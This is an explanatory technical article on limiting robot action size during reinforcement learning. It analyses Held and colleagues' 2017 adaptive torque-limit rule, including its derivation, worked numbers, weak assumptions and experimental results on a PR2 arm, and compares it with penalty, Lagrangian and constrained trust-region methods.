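# Adaptive limits on action size in reinforcement learning

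## Why the size of an agent's actions is limited during training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so that actions with high scores become more likely. In a simulation, a bad trial wastes a little computing time. If the agent controls a real robot arm or car, a bad trial can break the machine, the object it is handling, or something nearby. Bad trials are most common at the start of training, before the agent has learned much about the machine.

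One response is to cap how hard the machine can push, or how fast it can move, during training. Engineers can keep the cap constant or adjust it as they gather evidence about the danger. It is not obvious which works better at the start of training, when they have the least evidence.

### The parts of a learning agent

At every step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, such as joint angles and speeds or a camera image. It responds with an action, such as a torque (a turning force, in newton-metres, N·m) for each motor. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and is now usually a neural network. Each action earns a reward, a number defined by the designer, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the weighted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a constant slightly below 1, so later rewards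 count for less.

An agent that always repeated its current best guess would rarely find a better one, so training adds randomness, called exploration noise, to the actions. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) uses a common form in which the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve for each state, and the agent draws its torque at random from that curve. With a mean of 0.5 N·m and a standard deviation of 1 N·m, about one draw in 44 exceeds 2.5 N·m. A robot that receives twenty commands a second will get such a torque about every two seconds on average.

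Many systems also train a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward will follow a given action in a given state. The training procedure then shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted reward. A critic can also predict future danger if the designer trains it on a record of failures.

### Why failures come early

A policy fails most often early in training, when it is new to its environment.

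An agent can start from random network weights, so its first actions have nothing to do with the task. Some algorithms also begin with purely random actions to gather varied data. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a small four-legged robot that learns to walk from scratch in about an hour. Their version of Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm with a policy and critics, had a default of 5,000 random steps. They cut this to 2,000, or about four minutes of random movement, partly because random actions could damage the robot, and found that it learned about as well. A leg still broke during one learning run, though a missing screw may have contributed.

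The alternative is to train in simulation and then move the policy to the machine. This avoids most of the flailing, but the policy may not work as well on the real machine. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied this transfer in more than 100 training runs on an arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled car. The car had learned to park in simulation but often overshot on a real floor. Further training on the real machine can also make a policy worse. The critic learned its predictions under the simulator's physics, so it overrates some actions on the real machine. Training reinforces those actions, which take the machine into situations where the critic has even less data, and its errors grow.

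As and colleagues put an approximate bound on how far a wrong critic can push the policy off course in one update:

distortion ≤ β · C · qᴹ · e

Here e is the critic's error, β the size of the policy's learning step, C the sensitivity of that step to the critic's error, M the number of critic updates before each policy update, and q (below 1) the factor by which each critic update shrinks the error. Moving from the simulator to the physical robot suddenly makes e large. If q were 0.9, one critic update before each policy update would leave 90% of the error, and twenty would leave about 12%. The experimental results are qualitatively consistent with this. Updating the policy after every critic update did not improve performance on any of the three robots, while waiting for twenty critic updates and taking smaller policy steps improved it steadily.

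That makes learning more stable, but it does not limit the force of a wrong action. People still handled resets and safety in these experiments.

### What an action limit does

An action limit is a cap on the size of what the agent may command: a torque, a speed, a force. The simplest way to impose one is hard clipping. If the policy outputs a torque T and the limit is T_lim, the motor receives

T′ = max(min(T, T_lim), −T_lim).

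Under a limit of 1 N·m, a commanded torque of 2.4 N·m becomes 1 N·m, a command of −2.4 N·m becomes −1 N·m, and a command of 0.6 N·m is unchanged. The clip doesn't depend on the state or the task, but it changes what the agent experiences. If commands are drawn from the same bell curve as before, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, clipping sets about 31% of them to +1 N·m and about 7% to −1 N·m, so the machine spends more than a third of its time at the limit. When the limit later moves, the policy may have to adapt to what is in effect a different machine, and Held and colleagues accept that this slows learning.

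Clipping is meant to lower the expected damage by making each failure less severe. Expected damage is the average harm, counting both how often the policy fails and how bad each failure is. Clipping does not make the policy better at avoiding failures. It also relies on an assumption, stated by Held and colleagues, that a robot that breaks a safety condition does less damage at low torque than at high torque. This seems right for an arm bumping into a cup, but it may not hold for every machine.

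### Uncertainty that shrinks with data

Adjusting a limit according to risk requires an estimate of the risk. One way to get one is to measure the agent's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. This differs from randomness in the environment, such as a patchy floor that sometimes grips and sometimes doesn't, which more data can't remove. A single network gives little sign of epistemic uncertainty, because its output for an unfamiliar state is a number like any other. The usual remedy is an ensemble of several networks trained separately on the same problem. Their outputs tend to differ more where data are scarce, so the size of the differences serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

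*MoDem-V2* (Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) uses an ensemble of five value networks to choose actions for a robot arm. The system scores each candidate plan by the average of the networks' value estimates minus ten times their standard deviation. A plan with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 7, while a plan with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0, so the first ranks higher despite its lower average. A designer could instead use the networks' disagreement to lower a torque or speed limit. Disagreement is only a proxy for ignorance, though, since five networks with similar training can all be wrong in the same way.

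### Two remedies that arrive late

Limiting an agent's actions would matter less if the agent could learn to be safe while learning the task. Two widely used methods take this approach, but neither protects against unsafe actions early in training.

The more formal of them puts a constraint on average cost. The designer defines a cost for unsafe events and asks for the policy with the highest return J whose expected total cost J_c stays below a budget d. The usual technique, the Lagrangian method, folds the constraint into the objective, J − λ(J_c − d), and adjusts the weight λ after each round of training:

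λ_new = λ_old + α(J_c − d),

with α a small step size. The update shows where the trouble lies. The weight on safety rises only after costs have gone over budget, so violations are the very thing that drives the correction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, observe that policies are usually far from safe at the beginning and that forcing the cost down at once produces sharp early spikes. They measured four algorithms with the classical update on two simulated tasks, pushing a box and driving a race car to a goal. Depending on the algorithm and task, the constraint was broken for 55% to 81% of training. Their own update, borrowed from control engineering, brought the range down to between 29% and 71%. These figures cover whole training runs, so they do not isolate the early part. But the design of the improved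 method is telling: it replaces the budget d with a temporary one that begins at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly towards d. That is reasonable in a simulator. On a real robot the temporary allowance would consist of real collisions.

The simpler method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something dangerous. This can work well by the end of training. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulated benchmark for damage in robot manipulation, reports that agents trained from scratch with a damage penalty completed over 80% of tasks safely, against almost 0% in the comparison. However, a penalty cannot influence a policy that has not yet learned from it.

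Lancaster and colleagues tested whether penalising high torque would prevent safety violations in MoDem, the system theirs was meant to replace. MoDem copies a policy from ten human or scripted demonstrations, then explores, planning with its own learned model of the world. They added the penalty to MoDem's reward and varied its strength over three orders of magnitude on four simulated tasks: two kinds of pushing, picking an object out of a bin, and turning a bottle upright in a robot hand. They counted a safety violation when the robot exceeded the manufacturer's torque limits or pressed on something with more than 100 N. The penalty helped reduce torque late in training, but there was still a large spike in torque as soon as exploration began, and the pattern of violations stayed very close to that of the unpenalised system. On the bottle task, the penalty also stopped the agent from learning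 at all.

Some of that spike arises because MoDem samples from the whole range of possible actions before its model has been trained on much of that range. An agent that explored more cautiously would presumably have a smaller spike. The replacement system cut violations largely by staying close to the demonstrations at first and gradually handing control to the planner. A tougher penalty, however, did not fix the spike's timing, and it is hard to see how it could have. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) similarly conclude that penalties and average-cost constraints in general can be unsafe during training, "especially initially", though they usually settle on a safer policy.

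### The trouble with a constant limit

A clip works from the first command, which is its great advantage over both methods. The difficulty is choosing the number.

A fixed high limit is a constant set at the most that the task or machine allows. Such a limit gives a trained agent the range it needs but doesn't stop an untrained one from doing damage. Lancaster and colleagues used constant limits on velocity, acceleration and torque in all their experiments. Even so, the older MoDem triggered a safety fault on the real robot arm within its first two exploration episodes, by pressing too hard on a ramp that it was meant to push a block up.

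A fixed low limit is a constant set low enough that even frequent failures do little damage. It works early in training but remains in place afterwards. An arm that can apply only small torques does everything more slowly, and below some threshold it cannot move the block up the ramp at all, however good its policy becomes. Sometimes no value is both low enough to be safe and high enough for the task. Finding a suitable value means tuning the limit for each task on real hardware, which carries the risks that the limit was supposed to remove.

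This is a reason to start with a low limit and raise it during training. A scheduled limit rises with elapsed training or task success. Because it doesn't take risk into account, it can rise while the agent is still dangerous. An adaptive limit rises or falls according to the estimated or measured risk.

A fixed low limit is a harder baseline for an adaptive limit to beat than a fixed high one. Almost any lower limit would reduce early damage compared with the high one. But an adaptive limit will often be low at the start of training too, so it may be no safer than the fixed low limit at that stage. Its benefit would have to come later, as faster or better performance without extra harm.

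A system can be judged partly by what signal changes the limit and how often the limit changes. A count of past failures is solid evidence, but the failures have to happen first. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can indicate a problem before anything goes wrong, but it can also be mistaken. If the limit changes only between batches of trials, it cannot respond to a surprise in the middle of a batch.

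Krasowski and colleagues classify methods by what they guarantee during and after training: some only encourage safety, some bound the probability of harm, and some rule harm out. Ruling harm out requires a model that covers every safety-relevant behaviour of the machine and its surroundings, which is often unavailable when a robot has to learn by trial. Clipping by itself guarantees only that no command exceeds a certain size, so how much it improves safety depends on how closely harm is related to the size of the command.

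## A torque limit set from the measured failure rate

In 2017, Held and colleagues published a rule that sets a robot's torque limit from how often the robot fails and how much harm a failure could do at a given torque. After each small batch of trials, the rule uses the latest failure rate to set the limit for the next batch. They tested the rule on the task of swirling a full cup in a horizontal circle without tipping it. A robot arm learned the task in simulation and then had to adapt to a machine with different physical properties.

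### From expected damage to a torque limit

On each timestep the robot may do some damage d, which is zero or more. The aim is to find the policy π that solves

maximise E[R | π] subject to E[d | π] ≤ D_safe.

Here R is the return, E is an average over the randomness in the policy and its surroundings, and D_safe is the highest average damage the designer will tolerate. For a self-driving car, Held and colleagues suggest a limit of 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles. They want the constraint to hold in every batch of training as well as for the final policy.

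Measuring E[d] directly would mean breaking things, so they replace it with something easier to count. The designer writes down a safety condition on the state, u(s) ≤ u_lim. For the cup, u is the tilt of the robot's hand away from straight down, and u_lim is the largest tilt that carries no risk of a spill. Let U be the event that the robot violates the condition on a given timestep. The probability of U is the unsafety rate p_u, which the designer estimates as the fraction of timesteps with a violation. Splitting the average damage by whether a violation occurs gives

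E[d] = p_u · E[d | U] + (1 − p_u) · E[d | not U].

Held and colleagues assume that damage can occur only during a violation, so the second term is zero. The average damage during a violation cannot exceed the worst damage during a violation, d_max, and therefore

E[d] ≤ p_u · d_max.

The torque limit enters through d_max. They assume that the worst damage is proportional to the limit, d_max = α · T_lim for some constant α. Dividing both sides by α expresses D_safe in newton-metres, and the constraint becomes

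p_u · T_lim ≤ D_safe.

With D_safe at 0.5 N·m, a robot that is unsafe on every timestep may use up to 0.5 N·m of torque. One that is unsafe half the time may use up to 1 N·m, and one that is unsafe a sixth of the time may use up to 3 N·m, the highest limit in the simulated experiments. Removing α makes the rule easy to apply, but a designer who does not know α cannot tell how many spills or broken cups a D_safe of 0.5 N·m permits.

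The robot learns to hold the cup upright because the reward includes a penalty that grows with the square of the cup's tilt. The torque limit only reduces damage while the robot is learning.

### How the limit moves

Training begins with a limit below D_safe. Since p_u cannot exceed 1, p_u · T_lim then stays below D_safe however bad the policy is. In simulation, Held and colleagues started at 0.1 N·m with D_safe at 0.5. They did not follow this rule on the physical robot, because its joints had too much friction to move at low torque. There they started at 1.8 N·m with D_safe at 1.3, which satisfies the constraint only if the robot is unsafe less than 72% of the time.

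Each iteration then has five steps:

1. Run the policy for a batch of episodes under the current limit.
2. Update the policy from the results.
3. Measure p_u, the fraction of timesteps in the batch with a violation.
4. Predict the rate for the next batch, p′_u = p_u + Δp_u1 + Δp_u2.
5. Set T_lim = D_safe / p′_u.

The prediction is necessary because p_u describes the old policy under the old limit, and the next batch will run a new policy under a new limit. Δp_u1 allows for the change in limit, and Δp_u2 allows for the change in policy. Adding them is cautious because the probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

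### The allowance for a new limit

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the policy's bell curve in a given state, and suppose the limit rises. A draw that was already inside the old range, from −T_lim to T_lim, reaches the motor unchanged, so only draws outside it can have a different effect. The probability of such a draw is

1 − F(T_lim) + F(−T_lim),

where F(x) is the probability of drawing a torque below x. Held and colleagues average this over the states in the last batch and assume that every such draw makes the robot unsafe. The result is Δp_u1.

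With a limit of 1 N·m, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.51 N·m, Δp_u1 is 0.05. For the bell curve in the earlier clipping example (mean 0.5, standard deviation 1), it is about 0.38. The formula does not include the new limit, so raising the limit from 1 N·m to 1.01 N·m requires the same allowance as raising it from 1 N·m to 3 N·m. The same formula applies when the limit falls, even though a lower limit cannot allow any torque that the old one blocked.

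### The allowance for a new policy

Δp_u2 requires a measure of how far an update moves the policy, which is hard to determine from the changes in a neural network's weights. Held and colleagues instead use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a learning algorithm that restricts the movement directly. Schulman, Levine and colleagues introduced it in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015).

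TRPO measures the difference between two policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q,

D_KL(p ‖ q) = the average of log(p(x) / q(x)) over draws x from p.

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows as q gives less probability to outcomes that are common under p. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, it equals (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²).

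The algorithm collects data with the old policy and then looks for a new policy that maximises the average of

[π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] · A(s, a).

A is the advantage, meaning how much better action a is than the old policy's average action in state s. The ratio reweights the old data, so an action that the new policy would choose twice as often counts double. But the states still come from the old policy, and a very different policy would visit different ones. TRPO therefore limits the new policy's average KL divergence from the old one to a small constant δ. The policies within this limit make up the trust region. The algorithm also shortens any step that breaks the KL limit or fails to improve the estimate. Schulman and colleagues found that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

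To turn δ into a probability, Held and colleagues assume that an update barely changes the standard deviation and that it uses up the whole KL allowance. Setting (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2σ² equal to δ gives

|μ₁ − μ₂| = σ√(2δ).

Two bell curves of equal width cross halfway between their means. The area that they share is therefore twice the tail of one curve beyond the crossing point:

A_I = 2Φ(−√(δ/2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below x. The remaining probability, 1 − A_I, has moved to different actions. If all of those actions are unsafe, then

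Δp_u2 = 1 − 2Φ(−√(δ/2)).

With δ = 0.05, √(δ/2) is 0.158 and Φ(−0.158) is 0.437, so Δp_u2 is about 0.126. They used a smaller δ of 0.01 for pre-training in simulation, where Δp_u2 is 0.056. They raised δ for the new machine so that the policy would adapt faster.

Both μ and σ have dropped out of the formula, so Δp_u2 is the same in every state and after every update. It works as a fixed safety margin, which also caps the torque limit. With a D_safe of 0.5, the limit would be only about 4 N·m even if the robot never violated the safety condition and Δp_u1 were zero. For the limit to reach 3 N·m, p_u and Δp_u1 together must fall to about 0.04.

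### One update in numbers

Suppose the robot was unsafe on 30% of timesteps in the last batch, Δp_u1 is 0.05, δ is 0.05 and D_safe is 0.5 N·m. Then

p′_u = 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.126 = 0.476

T_lim = 0.5 / 0.476 ≈ 1.05 N·m.

Using the measured rate alone would give a torque limit of 0.5 / 0.30 = 1.67 N·m. If the unsafety rate then rose to 0.476, the product p_u · T_lim would be 0.79, almost 60% over the allowance of 0.5.

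The limit can also fall. If the measured rate doubled to 0.60 and the two allowances stayed the same, the next limit would be 0.64 N·m. But the limit would change only at the end of the batch. A batch on the new machine was five episodes of 200 50-millisecond timesteps, so a robot that suddenly became unsafe could spend up to 50 seconds under the old limit.

### Where the rule is stricter than it needs to be

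Several of the assumptions overstate the danger. The bound assumes that every violation does the worst possible damage. If a typical violation does a tenth of that, the expected damage is a tenth of the bound. Most of the changed actions will also be harmless, since a slightly different torque rarely tips a cup.

This caution can stop the limit from rising at all. Suppose the policy with a mean of 0.5 N·m and a standard deviation of 1 N·m is unsafe on only 5% of timesteps. At a limit of 0.7 N·m, more than half of its draws fall outside the limit, so Δp_u1 is about 0.54. The predicted rate is 0.05 + 0.54 + 0.126 ≈ 0.71, which gives a new limit of 0.70 N·m. The limit has stopped moving, although p_u · T_lim is only 0.035 against an allowance of 0.5. A low limit puts more draws outside it, which raises Δp_u1 and keeps the limit low. Even if the policy stopped failing, the limit would stop rising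 again just below 1 N·m.

A real policy has a different bell curve in each state, and its randomness usually shrinks as it learns, so the limit doesn't have to stay stuck. On the physical robot, Held and colleagues halved the policy's variance to avoid unsafe random actions. Halving the variance also lowers Δp_u1 when the typical torque is well inside the limit.

### Where the rule may not be strict enough

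Held and colleagues assumed that damage is proportional to torque and did not measure the relationship. They note that a designer can substitute another function.

Damage may not be proportional to the torque limit. The simulated benchmark *OopsieVerse* models mechanical damage as zero up to a threshold load and proportional to the excess above it, by analogy with the point at which a material yields or breaks. If damage depended on torque in this way, with a threshold of 0.8 N·m, doubling the limit from 1 to 2 N·m would multiply the worst damage by six, while the proportional rule predicts a factor of two. This only illustrates how the rule could fail, because the benchmark's formula is itself a modelling choice and its load is a contact force, not a torque.

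Damage might instead depend on the energy of a collision. A joint that accelerates freely from rest under a constant torque for a fixed time reaches a speed proportional to the torque, so its energy grows with the square of the torque. If a squared rule and a proportional rule agree at 1 N·m, the squared rule allows only 1.7 N·m where the proportional rule allows 3. Below 1 N·m, the squared rule allows more torque than the proportional rule. For a robot that is always unsafe, the limits would be 0.71 N·m and 0.5 N·m respectively. On this model, the proportional rule is cautious early in training, while the limit is low, and becomes risky later.

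The assumption that damage occurs only during a violation also makes the rule underestimate damage. In the cup task, the arm could hit a shelf while holding the cup upright, and the rule would count no damage.

Another problem with Δp_u1 is that its formula covers only one torque, but the arm has seven joints under the same limit. If each joint independently had a 5% chance of drawing a torque outside the limit, the chance that at least one did so would be about 30%. Using 0.30 for Δp_u1 in the worked example lowers the new limit from 1.05 to 0.69 N·m. Δp_u2 does not have this problem, because the KL divergence can cover all seven torques together and the formula for the overlap still holds.

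Held and colleagues also feed the current torque limit into the policy network, which helps it adapt to a changing limit. As a result, a new limit can shift the whole bell curve, including the part inside the old range that the derivation of Δp_u1 treats as unchanged. The effect is probably small when the limit changes only slightly, but neither allowance covers it.

The assumption of equal standard deviations matters less. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses Pinsker's inequality, by which the share of probability that moves between two distributions is at most √(D_KL / 2). With δ = 0.05 this bound is 0.158, whatever the shapes of the distributions. Replacing 0.126 with 0.158 in the worked example lowers the new limit only from 1.05 to 0.98 N·m.

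Sampling error is a larger concern. A batch of five episodes has 1,000 timesteps, but they are not independent, since a cup tipped on one timestep is likely to be tipped on the next. If the true unsafety rate is 0.30, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.015 if every timestep is independent and about 0.20 if each episode is either safe or unsafe throughout. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two. If the batch happens to give an estimate of 0.10, the rule sets a limit of 1.81 N·m, with the same allowances as before. The true rate times this limit is 0.30 × 1.81 = 0.54, which is over the allowance even if the policy gets no worse.

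Held and colleagues saw the estimated damage exceed D_safe in some simulated trials, which they attributed to randomness in small batches. With larger batches, it stayed within D_safe in all their experiments. A designer could use an upper confidence bound on p_u instead of the plain estimate, but with so little data this would make the torque limit much stricter. A standard 95% bound (Hoeffding's inequality) adds 0.55 to the estimate for five independent episodes and 0.17 for fifty.

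### States that the old policy did not visit

The most serious gap is that both allowances are averages over the states in the last batch. Held and colleagues say it is complex to estimate how a new limit changes which states the robot visits, so they use the old states as an approximation, as TRPO does. But each changed action leads to a slightly different state, where the robot chooses its next action, and the differences can build up over an episode.

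A step in the proof by Schulman and colleagues gives a way to calculate the worst case. Suppose that 12.6% of the action distribution changes in every state, and pair the random draws of the old and new policies so that they agree as often as possible. The probability that they have chosen identical actions for t steps is then at least

(1 − 0.126)ᵗ.

The probability that the two runs have not yet separated could be as low as about 51% after five steps (a quarter of a second), 26% after ten and 7% after twenty. Averaged over an episode of 200 steps, the probability that they have separated could be as high as 96%. A policy that was almost never unsafe could in principle become unsafe nearly all the time after one update, even though Δp_u2 allows an increase of only 12.6 percentage points.

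Allowing for this possibility would push p′_u to about 1 after every update, so the limit would never rise much above 0.5 N·m, however well the robot performed. The theory can justify a higher limit only by assuming that the worst case does not happen.

The calculation usually overstates the effect of changed actions, because it treats two runs as separate once any torque differs. A slightly different torque normally leaves the cup in nearly the same place, and a good policy corrects small errors. A less extreme problem is more plausible, because the safety condition depends on the state and an unsafe state can last. Suppose that one action in a hundred changes, that each change tips the cup, and that the arm takes twenty steps to bring it upright. In a 200-step episode, the cup would tip about twice and be unsafe for about forty timesteps, so changing 1% of the actions would raise p_u by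 about twenty percentage points. Held and colleagues observe that the robot has more trouble recovering from small errors at higher torques, so the problem may get worse as the limit rises.

In *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?*, Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) point out that the KL limit also allows large changes in a few states, because it controls only an average. For example, a divergence of 1 in 5% of states and 0 in all the others gives an average of 0.05. In the affected 5%, about half of the action distribution has moved, and these could be the states in which the cup is close to tipping. Trivedi and colleagues propose restricting the overlap between the old and new policies instead, using a slightly different measure from the one in Δp_u2. They tested whether this keeps learning stable in simulation, but did not test whether it prevents damage.

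Held and Abbeel, the first and last authors of the torque-limit paper, worked on the problem of changing states again in the same year. With Achiam and colleagues, they proved that the total change in the distribution of visited states is at most

2γ / (1 − γ) × the average change in the action distribution,

where γ is the discount factor and states count for less the later they occur. The total change adds up every increase and every decrease, so it cannot exceed 2. With γ = 0.95, as in the cup task, the multiplier is 38. A 12.6% change in actions gives a bound of 4.8, which rules nothing out. To guarantee that no more than 10% of the state distribution moved, δ would have to be below 0.0001, more than 500 times smaller than the value on the new machine. The policy would then learn very slowly.

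Their own method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), puts the safety constraint inside the policy update. Among the policies in the trust region, it looks for the one with the highest expected reward whose predicted safety cost stays within a budget. The proven guarantee is again loose. The cost after an update can exceed the budget by up to

√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average change in future cost that the new policy's actions produce in any state. With the settings of the cup task this is about 120 times ε, and with CPO's own settings about 5,600 times ε. In simulation, the cost nevertheless stayed close to the budget. This suggests that the worst-case formulas are far too pessimistic about ordinary updates, which is also some comfort for the torque-limit rule.

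Achiam and colleagues say of the torque-limit paper that "the assumptions they make restrict the applicability of their methods", without saying which ones. CPO avoids the assumption about torque and damage, but its guarantee holds only if the policy already meets the constraint, which it may not early in training. If it doesn't, the algorithm first changes the policy to bring it closer to meeting the constraint, and meanwhile the robot's failures are as forceful as before.

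Later trust-region methods have kept the constraint in the update. According to *CSPO* (2026), C-TRPO (2025) adds a safety term to the distance between policies, so that updates become more cautious near the constraint boundary. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) aim for zero violations and require each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. *ProSh* (2025), whose method restricts the agent's actions, criticises earlier trust-region methods such as CPO because their safety bounds are accurate only close to the current policy and do not formally guarantee a safe update, even late in training.

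### The 5% cap

To deal with the problem of changing states, Held and colleagues cap each increase in the torque limit at 5%. They compare this to the KL limit, since both are meant to keep the next batch similar to the last. In the worked example, the cap would let a previous limit of 1 N·m rise to 1.05 N·m, almost exactly what the rule gives, but would let a previous limit of 0.8 N·m rise only to 0.84 N·m. Decreases have no cap, so the limit can fall as far as the rule requires in one step.

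The 5% figure does not come from the derivation, and the cap doesn't restore the guarantee. The cap limits how fast T_lim can rise, but p_u can still jump when the policy changes. Suppose the limit is 3 N·m, the highest in the simulated experiments, and an update makes the robot unsafe on every timestep. The product is then 3 N·m, six times the allowance, until the batch ends. The cap does help with ordinary errors. If a lucky batch makes the robot look much safer than it is, the limit rises by only 5%, and the next batch can correct the mistake.

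The cap also controls the limit at the start of training. Even if the first batches in simulation were as bad as the formula permits, with p_u and Δp_u1 both equal to 1, the rule would allow 0.5 / 2.126 ≈ 0.24 N·m, more than twice the starting limit of 0.1 N·m. The cap therefore determines at least the first 17 increases, during which the limit rises by 5% per batch regardless of the measured failure rate. Under the assumption about damage, this is safe because even constant failure stays within the allowance when the limit is below 0.5 N·m. A constant limit just under 0.5 N·m would meet the same bound from the first batch without any estimate of risk, while the adaptive limit needs at least 33 increases to get that high. Reaching 3 N·m takes at least 70 increases, or nearly an hour of motion.

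## What the torque-limit rule achieved on a robot arm

Held and colleagues tested the rule on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, first in simulation and then on the real machine. They published plots of the torque limit and of the product p_u · T_lim, along with a count of spilled almonds, which is the only direct measurement of harm.

### The task and the pre-training

In the cup-swirling task, the policy controlled the seven joints of the robot's left arm. On each timestep it received the joint angles, the joint speeds and the direction the hand was pointing, and it produced a torque for each joint. The penalty for tilting the cup had a weight of 0.001 and applied to any tilt, while p_u counted only tilts large enough to risk a spill. Held and colleagues do not give this threshold angle in degrees, but it affects the results, because a smaller threshold would raise p_u and so lower the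 torque limit for the same motion.

The researchers pre-trained the policy in a physics simulator with 50 episodes per batch, starting each episode with the arm in a random position. They varied the torque limit during pre-training so that the policy would already have trained under different limits before it reached the new environment. There, they cut the batch to 5 episodes so that the policy would adapt faster.

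### A lighter arm in simulation

For the simulated test, Held and colleagues divided all of the arm's masses and damping by between 10 and 100, and its moments of inertia by 10. Leaving gravity and friction aside, a joint with a tenth of the inertia accelerates ten times as fast under the same torque, so torques that had moved the arm gently in pre-training now moved it violently. With less damping, a moving joint also took longer to slow down. These changes made the test hard for the policy but probably favoured a torque limit, because they made high torque more dangerous.

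The experiment compared an adaptive limit, which started at 0.1 N·m and could rise to 3 N·m, with a constant limit of 3 N·m. D_safe was set to 0.5, and the experiment used five random seeds for each version. Both policies often tipped the cup in the first iterations. The constant limit produced large expected damage, especially at the start, while the adaptive limit kept it below 0.5. The adaptive limit sometimes fell when the arm became less safe.

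"Expected damage" in these plots is p_u · T_lim by definition. If both arms are unsafe on 80% of timesteps at the start, the arm with a limit of 0.1 N·m scores 0.08 and the arm with a limit of 3 N·m scores 2.4. That thirtyfold gap would appear even if torque had no effect on how much the cup spilled. The later iterations are more informative, because expected damage can stay below 0.5 under a high limit only if the arm has become safer.

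Held and colleagues tested a fixed high limit, 3 N·m, but not a fixed low one, so their results do not show that adapting the limit is better than keeping it low. A constant 0.1 N·m would have scored very well on their measure, since p_u · T_lim could never have exceeded 0.1. An arm that weak may well swirl the cup slowly or badly, but they report no rewards for either version they tested, so the benefit of raising the limit is unknown. An intermediate constant, such as 1 N·m, would also have been a useful comparison.

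### How much the risk estimate did at the start

Held and colleagues do not report how long the torque limit takes to rise from 0.1 to 3 N·m, but their settings imply at least 58 minutes. That figure comes from 70 increases at 50 seconds of motion per batch, and it excludes resets and the time to compute updates.

For much of that climb, the failure rate does not affect the limit, because the 5% cap alone determines it. How long this lasts depends on whether Held and colleagues also capped the predicted rate p′_u at 1, which they do not say. If they did, the rule never gives a limit below 0.5 N·m before the 5% cap is applied, and the failure rate has no effect for about 33 iterations, or 27 minutes. If they did not, it has no effect for at least the first 17 increases, or 14 minutes.

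In this first stretch, the adaptive limit behaved like a scheduled limit that began low and rose by 5% per batch. Its early advantage over the 3 N·m limit came from the low starting value and slow growth. The risk estimate could matter only later, once the limit was high enough for a bad policy to break the damage constraint. The experiments did not compare the adaptive limit with a plain schedule, so it is unclear how much the estimate contributed at that stage.

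### Removing the allowances

Held and colleagues tested parts of the estimate by comparing the full rule with versions that left out the allowance for a new torque limit (Δp_u1), the allowance for a new policy (Δp_u2), or both, again with five seeds each. Only the full rule stayed within the damage limit.

The earlier worked example, with a measured unsafety rate of 0.30, shows how much room each version leaves for a worse next batch. The figures ignore the 5% cap.

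| Version of the rule | Predicted unsafety rate | New limit (N·m) |
|---|---|---|
| Both allowances | 0.476 | 1.05 |
| Without Δp_u1 | 0.426 | 1.17 |
| Without Δp_u2 | 0.350 | 1.43 |
| Neither | 0.300 | 1.67 |

With neither allowance, any rise in the failure rate above 0.30 breaks the constraint. This version predictably failed, since a rate measured over five episodes will often be a little too low. Having only one allowance was not enough either, which is a more useful finding.

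But the experiment doesn't show that these particular formulas are the right ones. Held and colleagues did not test a simpler rule that adds a fixed margin to the measured rate. In this example, a margin of 0.2 would leave slightly more room than the two allowances do. Every version also kept the 5% cap, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the cap contributed.

The result also isn't about early training, because no version can break the constraint while the torque limit is below 0.5 N·m. The violations must therefore have come after at least 33 increases in the limit, almost half an hour of motion into the run.

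### Violations with small batches

The full rule also violated the safety limit in some small-batch runs when Held and colleagues tested it with four values of D_safe. Larger batches eliminated these violations.

The paper does not give the size of those batches, but a reliable estimate can take a long time on a physical robot. With the 50 episodes per batch used in pre-training, each iteration would take more than eight minutes of motion, and raising the limit from 0.1 to 3 N·m would take at least 9.7 hours. If something went wrong at the start of a batch, the robot would stay under the old limit for all of those eight minutes. Letting the limit grow by more than 5% per iteration would shorten the process but weaken the protection against a batch that went well by chance.

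The main comparison may hide some violations because it plots the mean and variance over five runs. The mean can stay below the allowance even when one run exceeds it, which matters to someone with a single robot.

### The physical arm

On the real PR2, Held and colleagues had to start with a limit of 1.8 N·m because of friction, and they also increased all the policy's torques by 30%. p_u · T_lim stayed below the D_safe of 1.3 in all three runs, each with a different seed.

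This result is weaker than the simulated one because the starting limit was already above D_safe. An arm that was unsafe throughout the first batch would have exceeded the allowance by 38% before the rule first adjusted the limit. The real arm kept p_u below 0.72, as required in the first batch, presumably because pre-training had produced a good enough policy.

D_safe was also higher, at 1.3, which is 2.6 times its value in the main simulated comparison. The rule would therefore permit 3 N·m once the measured unsafety rate and Δp_u1 added up to about 0.31, compared with 0.04 in simulation. Friction may justify some of the difference, because it absorbs part of the torque, so each newton-metre moves the cup less violently. However, Held and colleagues don't explain why they chose 1.3, and their plot for the physical robot doesn't include a fixed limit for comparison.

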